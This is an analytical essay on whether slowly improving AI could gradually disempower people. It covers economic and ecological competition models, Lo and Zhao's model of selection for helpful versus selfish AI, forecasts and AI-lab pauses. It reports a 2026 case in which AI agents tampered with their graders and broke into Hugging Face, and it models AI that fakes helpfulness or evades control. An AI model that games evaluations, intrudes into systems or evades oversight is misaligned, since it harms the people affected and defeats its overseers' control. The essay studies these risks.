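In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that keep close human oversight will lose to those that give AI more control. People will also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gain from automation can use their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder to protect people's jobs through either.

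Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, through shares or government payments, but they control an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is growing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models disempowerment as an unintended result of many AI systems acting together, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

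No step in this process requires sudden progress. AI could take over one job at a time for 200 years, with each replacement making sense to the company that made it. The result would be succession if AI ended up running the economy and the state by itself and people could not reverse this. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions does not by itself permanently disempower people. People keep control of a decision they hand to AI if they can still take it back.

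The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it. In his view, their account comes close to describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers unlikely. People act on what they expect a technology to do, just as bank customers withdraw their money when they fear the bank will collapse. He therefore expects major social conflict over AI, perhaps well before AI can replace people, and thinks this conflict could redirect or reverse the process.

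Jedlička gives a good reason to reject any smooth extrapolation from today's trends. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that those who resist will eventually lose to those who don't, and Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would win. His own example of human influence on technology is modern weapons development, where many of the deliberate choices people made led to more powerful weapons.

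How well resistance works may depend on when it happens. A general strike is powerful while people do most of the work, but it would achieve little if they did 1 percent of it. Slow growth gives people many years to act effectively, but it also makes each loss small enough to ignore.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

Some economists would reply that people will always have useful work, even if AI is better at everything. Their reason is comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to David Ricardo. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can produce 1,000 designs or carry out 100 repairs, while a person can do five of either. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each repair, while the person gives up only one.

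The person and the AI system can therefore both gain from trade. If the AI system gives four designs for each repair, the person does five repairs and receives 20 designs instead of producing five. The AI system gets five repairs for 20 designs instead of giving up 50 to do the repairs itself. Unlike ants or bees, people could also negotiate the terms with AI.

Comparative advantage means people can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that they can live on what they earn. An employer usually won't pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Suppose a machine can do a day of human work for $200, this cost falls by 2 percent a year, and a person needs $20 a day to live. After 114 years, wages for that work will be below subsistence, and anyone still doing it would need another source of income to survive.

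As with growth in capability, the outcome depends on whether the fall in cost has a limit. If the machine can never cost less than $30 a day, competition from it alone needn't push wages below $20. But AI could also make living more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues point out that it might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. If the cost of living rose to $40 a day, a $30 floor would no longer protect people.

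People who own land or shares, or who receive an income from the government, don't have to live on wages. Comparative advantage therefore matters less than whether people keep their property and political rights once others no longer need their labour, and economic theory can't guarantee that they will.

### When two populations compete

A standard model from ecology, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, describes two populations that compete for resources. For people, it is:

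dN_H/dt = rN_H(1 − (N_H + αN_A)/K_H)

N_H is the number of people, N_A is the number of AI units, and r is how fast the human population can grow. K_H is the number of people their resources could support if there were no AI, and K_A is the equivalent number for AI. α is the fraction of one person's resources that each AI unit uses up, so if α is 0.05, 20 AI units use up the resources of one person.

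If AI reaches its full population, K_A, it uses up resources that could have supported αK_A people. People persist only if

αK_A < K_H

Suppose that K_H is 10 billion people and α is 0.05. If people don't affect AI's resources, their population settles at these levels:

| AI population (billions of units) | People, nothing protected (billions) | People, with resources for 2 billion protected (billions) |
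|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 180 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 300 | 0 | 2 |

At a K_A of 100, AI takes the resources of 5 billion people, and the other 5 billion survive. At 300, it takes enough for 15 billion, but there is only enough for 10 billion, so the human population falls to zero. For any fixed α above zero, unbounded growth in K_A eventually reduces the human population to zero. The only exception in the table is when people have resources that AI can't use.

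How fast K_A grows determines only when this happens. If K_A starts at 100 and rises by one a year, it reaches the critical level of 200 after a century. If it rises logarithmically, as 100 + 10 ln(1 + t), it gets there in about 22,000 years. If it levels off at 150, the human population persists at 2.5 billion.

Unbounded growth in *capability* wouldn't necessarily exclude people, because K_A is the number of AI units the available resources can support, and a more capable AI population could be smaller. Physical limits also rule out an unbounded K_A, though in this example a K_A of 200 is enough to exclude people.

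The result also depends on α staying fixed. If AI becomes more efficient, or gets its energy from places where people don't live, α could fall as K_A rises. If α halves every time K_A doubles, the share that AI takes from people never changes. AI could also increase the resources available to people. If each unit of AI takes resources for 0.05 people but creates resources for 0.06, people benefit as AI grows. If it creates enough for only 0.03, people are still excluded, but not until K_A reaches 500.

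People may be able to defend themselves too. Suppose each billion people can take away the resources of 40 billion AI units, for instance by shutting down data centres. Ten billion people could then stop a small AI population from establishing itself, as long as K_A was below 400. But at a K_A of 300, an established AI population would still exclude people, so people would have to act before AI spread.

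### A model in which people and AI depend on each other

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a paper dated 18 November, study what happens when people and AI can help each other. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI, but their model shows that it can also favour AI that helps people. They make these main assumptions:

- AI systems belong to lineages, such as families of models that share software and infrastructure.
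- In each AI generation, there is some chance of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once.
- Each AI system either helps people, at some cost to its own reproduction, or uses all its resources to reproduce.
- After a shock, people repair some of the systems, and they may favour those that helped them. AI can also do some repairs itself.
- Helpful AI activity makes the human population grow faster and selfish activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people.

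An AI lineage that helps people grows more slowly in normal times but recovers better from a shock, because people repair its helpful systems. This advantage depends on people being able to tell which systems helped. If they repair helpful and selfish systems equally, selection favours no help at all, because helping slows growth without bringing any extra repair.

If people identify helpful systems perfectly and reward them only with repairs, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

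f = p/c − (1 − p)h

Here p is the chance of a shock, c is the fraction of its resources a system uses to help, and h is AI's ability to repair itself divided by people's ability to repair it. The share is zero if the formula gives a negative result, and it can't be more than 100 percent.

Both populations grow without limit if f is above a required share, which depends on how much good helpful AI does and how much harm selfish AI does. If f is below that share, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the human population falls to zero. Suppose that p is 5 percent, c is 10 percent and the required share is one-third:

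| AI's repair ability relative to people's | Share of helpful behaviour | Long-run result for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.5 percent | They grow |
| 0.3 | 21.5 percent | They die out |
| 0.6 | 0 percent | They die out |

In the middle row, selection still favours some help, but not enough for people to survive.

In the model, AI that can't repair itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, even if it helps people too little, as long as the harm it does is bounded. Fewer people would mean fewer repairs, so shocks would shrink the AI population and give people a chance to recover. This supports Butler's idea that machines would have reason to treat people well while they needed them, but much could change once machines can maintain themselves.

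Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which this protection could weaken. AI lineages could invest in repairing themselves. The AI population could also outgrow the supply of human repair work, even if the technology stayed the same. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people may leave the checking to others.

The outcome can also depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when shocks occurred, people won the race within ten human generations in 52 percent of cases. Early shocks slowed AI's expansion and gave the human population time to grow, which increased its ability to reward helpful systems.

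These results are less pessimistic than those of the competition model, partly because Lo and Zhao leave out competition for a fixed supply of land and energy. Both populations can grow forever in their model, which isn't possible on a finite planet. The basic competition model has the opposite problem, since it only allows AI to harm people. Lo and Zhao also assume that AI systems in a lineage act independently and, in most cases, that AI adapts immediately to changing conditions. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can reliably estimate the necessary figures.

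People could also control AI directly by restricting systems that seem selfish, but stronger penalties don't always work better in the model. In one example, helping reduces an AI system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent and evading control by 20 percent, and people misjudge one system in ten. Genuinely helpful systems then do best only if the penalty cuts a system's reproduction by between about 12 and 56 percent. A weaker penalty isn't enough to discourage selfishness, while a stronger one favours faking because genuinely helpful systems are sometimes punished by mistake.

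Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 case of AI systems working around human evaluation. During a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face. The agents still ran on computers that people owned, so the case is evidence of evasion but not of self-sufficiency.

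People may also have to maintain their control over AI systems. Suppose they stop penalising selfish systems and rewarding helpful ones. If helping reduces a system's growth by 5 percent and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, fully helpful systems become about 13 times rarer relative to selfish ones in that time.

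## Whether progress would continue: forecasts and decisions to stop

AI can't become humanity's successor if it stops improving while people are still ahead. The argument from slow growth therefore depends on somebody continuing to improve AI, perhaps for centuries.

Harris thinks only a disaster that destroyed civilization as we know it could stop AI progress, and he suggests a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact as examples. Otherwise, he says, "there's no brake to pull", arguing that intelligence and automation are so valuable that people will keep improving their machines if they can.

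He is right that a permanent stop is much harder than a temporary one. It would have to keep every later generation from resuming progress, and a war that set technology back by 200 years might only delay AI. But his list leaves out the possibility that people decide to stop, or that they lose interest, as they did in building faster aircraft. Slow growth also leaves more time for a disaster to happen.

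### The odds of lasting long enough

Suppose that each year there is the same small chance, h, that progress in AI ends for good. The chance that progress survives one year is 1 − h, and the chance that it survives T years is 1 − h multiplied by itself T times. When h is small, this is almost exactly

e^(−hT)

If h is 0.2 percent, progress has a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years but only a 61 percent chance of lasting 250. Slower growth therefore makes the crossing less likely as well as later. The table gives the chance that progress lasts long enough for three made-up values of h. The periods it covers include the 90 years the straight line took to get from 10 points to 100 and the 8,100 years the square-root curve took.

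| Years needed | h = 0.02% | h = 0.2% | h = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 90 | 98% | 84% | 17% |
| 250 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 14% | about 1 in 500 million |
| 8,100 | 20% | about 1 in 11 million | practically zero |

The crossing is strictly inevitable only if h, the yearly risk of a permanent halt, is zero until the crossing happens. If a 99 percent chance is enough to count as inevitable, h has to stay below about one in 5,000 if the crossing takes 50 years, one in 25,000 if it takes 250, and one in 100,000 if it takes a thousand. Someone who says that speed doesn't matter is assuming that h is lower when progress is slower, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

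The yearly risk h that progress ends could fall over time, for instance if people settled on several planets. Suppose h is 0.2 percent in the first century, 0.1 percent in the second, and halves every century after that. The yearly risks would add up to no more than 0.4, so the chance that progress never ends would be e^(−0.4), or 67 percent. Unbounded growth, however slow, would then have at least a two-in-three chance of passing any given level.

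Uncertainty about h also raises the chance that progress continues for a long time. If h is equally likely to be zero or 0.4 percent, it averages 0.2 percent, but the chance that progress lasts a thousand years is 51 percent, compared with 14 percent if h is known to be 0.2 percent. This is because there is a 50 percent chance that nothing ever stops progress. A forecast for the distant future therefore depends mostly on the probability that h is very close to zero.

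### Valuable technologies that people held back

Harris expects progress to continue because AI is too valuable to give up. This reasoning can be tested against the historical cases in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it, out of concern about harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of these cases for the group, and a colleague's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them.

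AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a table of cases, includes geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. According to the table, the idea dates from 1974 and was taboo among scientists until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Opposition to experiments outlasted the taboo, partly because opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, which is hard to do without experiments.

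Many countries have held back nuclear power. AI Impacts estimates that this loses billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Resistance grew from local campaigns into national movements. Its milestones include the cancellation of the Bodega Bay plant in the United States in 1964, an Italian referendum in 1987 and Germany's decision in 2011 to close its reactors. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima helped sustain opposition. Regulation also made the restraint last by raising construction costs in the United States about tenfold. Because companies built fewer plants, they learned less about building them cheaply, and nuclear power remained too expensive to compete in many places.

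In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first covid challenge trial took place only after several vaccines had passed ordinary trials and won approval. This reluctance to run challenge trials persists largely because ethics review boards get the blame if a trial they approve goes wrong but little credit if it goes well. Even so, researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials for other diseases between 1970 and 2018.

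These cases are good evidence against the idea that people pursue every technology that is valuable enough, but much weaker evidence that people can hold one back forever. The longest of these restraints has lasted about 60 years, and none covers every country. Governments can also break the rules in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its research on biological weapons. AI Impacts' biggest doubt is whether any one company or official could have captured much of what society would have gained from more reactors and faster trials. If not, the temptation may have been weaker than the total gains would imply.

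AI may well be harder to hold back. AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, and the field is too large and established for a taboo among a few scientists to stop it. Inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI system from one that is updating a search engine, whereas they can easily recognise a nuclear plant under construction. The restraint might also have to be nearly perfect, because a single AI system could endanger the whole world if it were powerful enough. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so preventing most plants removes most of the risk.

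### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two leading AI companies stopped some of their work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

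Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, he asked for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, according to the Greek outlet Insider.gr, citing Bloomberg. He soon endorsed Amodei's call, according to a Reuters article published by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. The US government did not join them, and in late September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

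Harris was therefore wrong to say that there is no brake, although companies have made little use of it so far. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's lasted only weeks, and OpenAI meant to resume training once doing so was safer. According to Shorouk News, OpenAI research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe said in a video interview that the leading labs were racing each other as if blindfolded.

A pause delays the crossing but doesn't rule it out. If AI needs 90 years of work to pass people and they stop work for ten, AI passes them after 100. If pauses recur and last 50 years on average, and the working periods between them last 100, a crossing that needs 900 years of work takes about 1,350. A pause also leaves more time for a disaster to prevent the crossing, but at an h of 0.2 percent, ten extra years lower the chance of a crossing by only about a fiftieth. The main benefit of a pause is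 time to make AI safer or to agree on a lasting limit.

The halting formula also applies to limits on AI progress. If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and an 8 percent chance of lasting 250 years. Over such long periods, whether a ban will hold is as uncertain as whether progress will continue.

### Aguirre's limit and the race

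Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable" and proposes a limit to prevent it. Governments would:

- keep track of the computing power that companies use to train and run large AI systems;
- cap that computing power, both by law and through security features built into the chips;
- hold developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence;
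- require extensive safety guarantees before anyone develops or releases the most capable systems.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce this limit because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers could still build very capable "Tool AI" as long as people can control it. He allows that humanity may one day decide to lift the limit and build more powerful systems, once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

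AI capability could keep growing under a fixed cap on computing power, because algorithms improve. Suppose the cap allows a thousandth of the computing power that a dangerous system would need today. If algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate they have been, developers could build the system within the cap in a little over six years. Even if algorithms became only 10 percent more efficient each year, it would take about 72 years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or rely on rules about what systems can do.

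The main objection is that anyone who stops will lose to a rival who doesn't. An essay in the magazine Quillette (2026) argues that science, finance and war reward innovation and punish restraint, and that no system of regulation has ever completely contained a powerful technology. Aguirre takes this objection seriously. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, he predicts that any proposal to stop will meet the reply that "they are going to rush ahead", where "they" means China to Americans and the United States to the Chinese. He sees four ways for such a race to end:

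- An agreement or outside force stops it.
- One side wins and stops the others.
- The sides destroy each other's ability to continue.
- Several sides reach superintelligence at about the same time.

Aguirre replies that winning would be worth little, because superhuman AI would take power from the people who built it. That would change the incentives. Suppose that two countries each score 3 if both stop and 1 if both race, while a country that stops alone scores 0. If racing alone scores 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. If racing alone scores only 2, because the winner loses control of its own AI, a country does better by stopping if it expects the other to stop, but it will still race if it expects the other to race. For both to stop, governments would therefore have to believe that winning would be worth little and be able to check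 that their rivals have stopped.

Slow growth weakens the objection. With Harris's machine, which is a million times faster than people, a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years. If AI instead gains one point a year on a scale where people score 100, a six-month lead is half a point. A country that stopped too early could notice its rival's progress and still have time to catch up.

### What AI researchers expect

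Surveys can record whether experts expect AI to become as capable as people, though they can't measure h directly. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, it writes to everyone it can reach who has published in a set of leading journals and conferences, pays those who respond, and doesn't mention the risks of AI in the invitation. In 2023, 2,778 people responded, or 15 percent of those contacted. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

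Respondents estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. These dates are poor evidence that progress will continue, because respondents had to assume it would. They were to suppose that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", a condition the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*. This assumption rules out the disasters on Harris's list and perhaps also a ban on AI.

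The wording of the question also affects the forecasts a lot. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2098, 56 years later than the date for doing every task. An AI system that could do every task should presumably be able to do every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

An older survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), used a similar condition but let people choose any year up to 5000, or "never". The median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2040, while the mean was 2081. A few very late answers raised the mean but barely affected the median, so reporting only the median omits forecasts that are especially relevant to slow growth.

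AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. For 2023, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question. In 2024, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent. Researchers disagreed widely in the 2024 survey, with a quarter giving 1 percent or less and a quarter giving 25 percent or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*.

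These answers aren't estimates of the chance of succession. Extinction caused by a virus designed with AI would count, even if no machines outlasted us. A succession that left people comfortable but powerless might not count, if respondents didn't consider it severe. Respondents may also have taken into account efforts to prevent a catastrophe. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI, so their optimism is no argument against restricting it.

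Worried researchers may be more likely to respond, but AI Impacts found little sign that this drove the results. In 2023, the median answer among people who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was also 5 percent. A self-selected group can give very different answers. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was asked a similar question beforehand, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

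Researchers are divided on whether AI progress should slow down. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent preferred faster global progress over the next five years, 29 percent the current pace and 34 percent slower progress. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Only 3.9 percent thought that nobody could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the poll as AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

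### An 80 percent chance by 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer in each group was 80 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's demanding definition of AGI. The system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

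The panel also estimated when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40 percent, which is 50 percent multiplied by the 80 percent chance they gave AGI of arriving this century. This figure is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions.

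The panel's forecasts of progress may be too cautious. Its experts predicted that METR's 80 percent time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. By 8 May, before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

The remaining 20 percent is the chance that the panel will not agree by 2100 that AGI exists, not the share of experts who think AGI is impossible. AGI might arrive in 2120, or a disaster, a ban or a technical obstacle might prevent it. AGI might exist but be too expensive, or its owners might keep it to themselves. Panelists might also disagree about whether a system meets the definition. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) criticised an earlier set of questions partly because they asked which description of progress panelists would choose, rather than what will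 happen.

The 80 percent isn't the chance of succession either, because AI could meet the panel's definition without being able to maintain itself or having aims of its own.

The forecast conflicts with the claim that AGI is certain this century, since the typical panelist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it won't arrive by 2100. But we can't calculate h, the annual chance of a permanent halt, from the forecast. If permanent halts explained the whole 20 percent, and AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2050, h would be about 0.9 percent, and progress would have an 11 percent chance of lasting 250 years. If AGI would otherwise have arrived only at the end of the century, h would be about 0.3 percent, and that chance would be 47 percent. Both values of h are probably too high, because permanent halts are only one of the reasons why AGI might not arrive by 2100.
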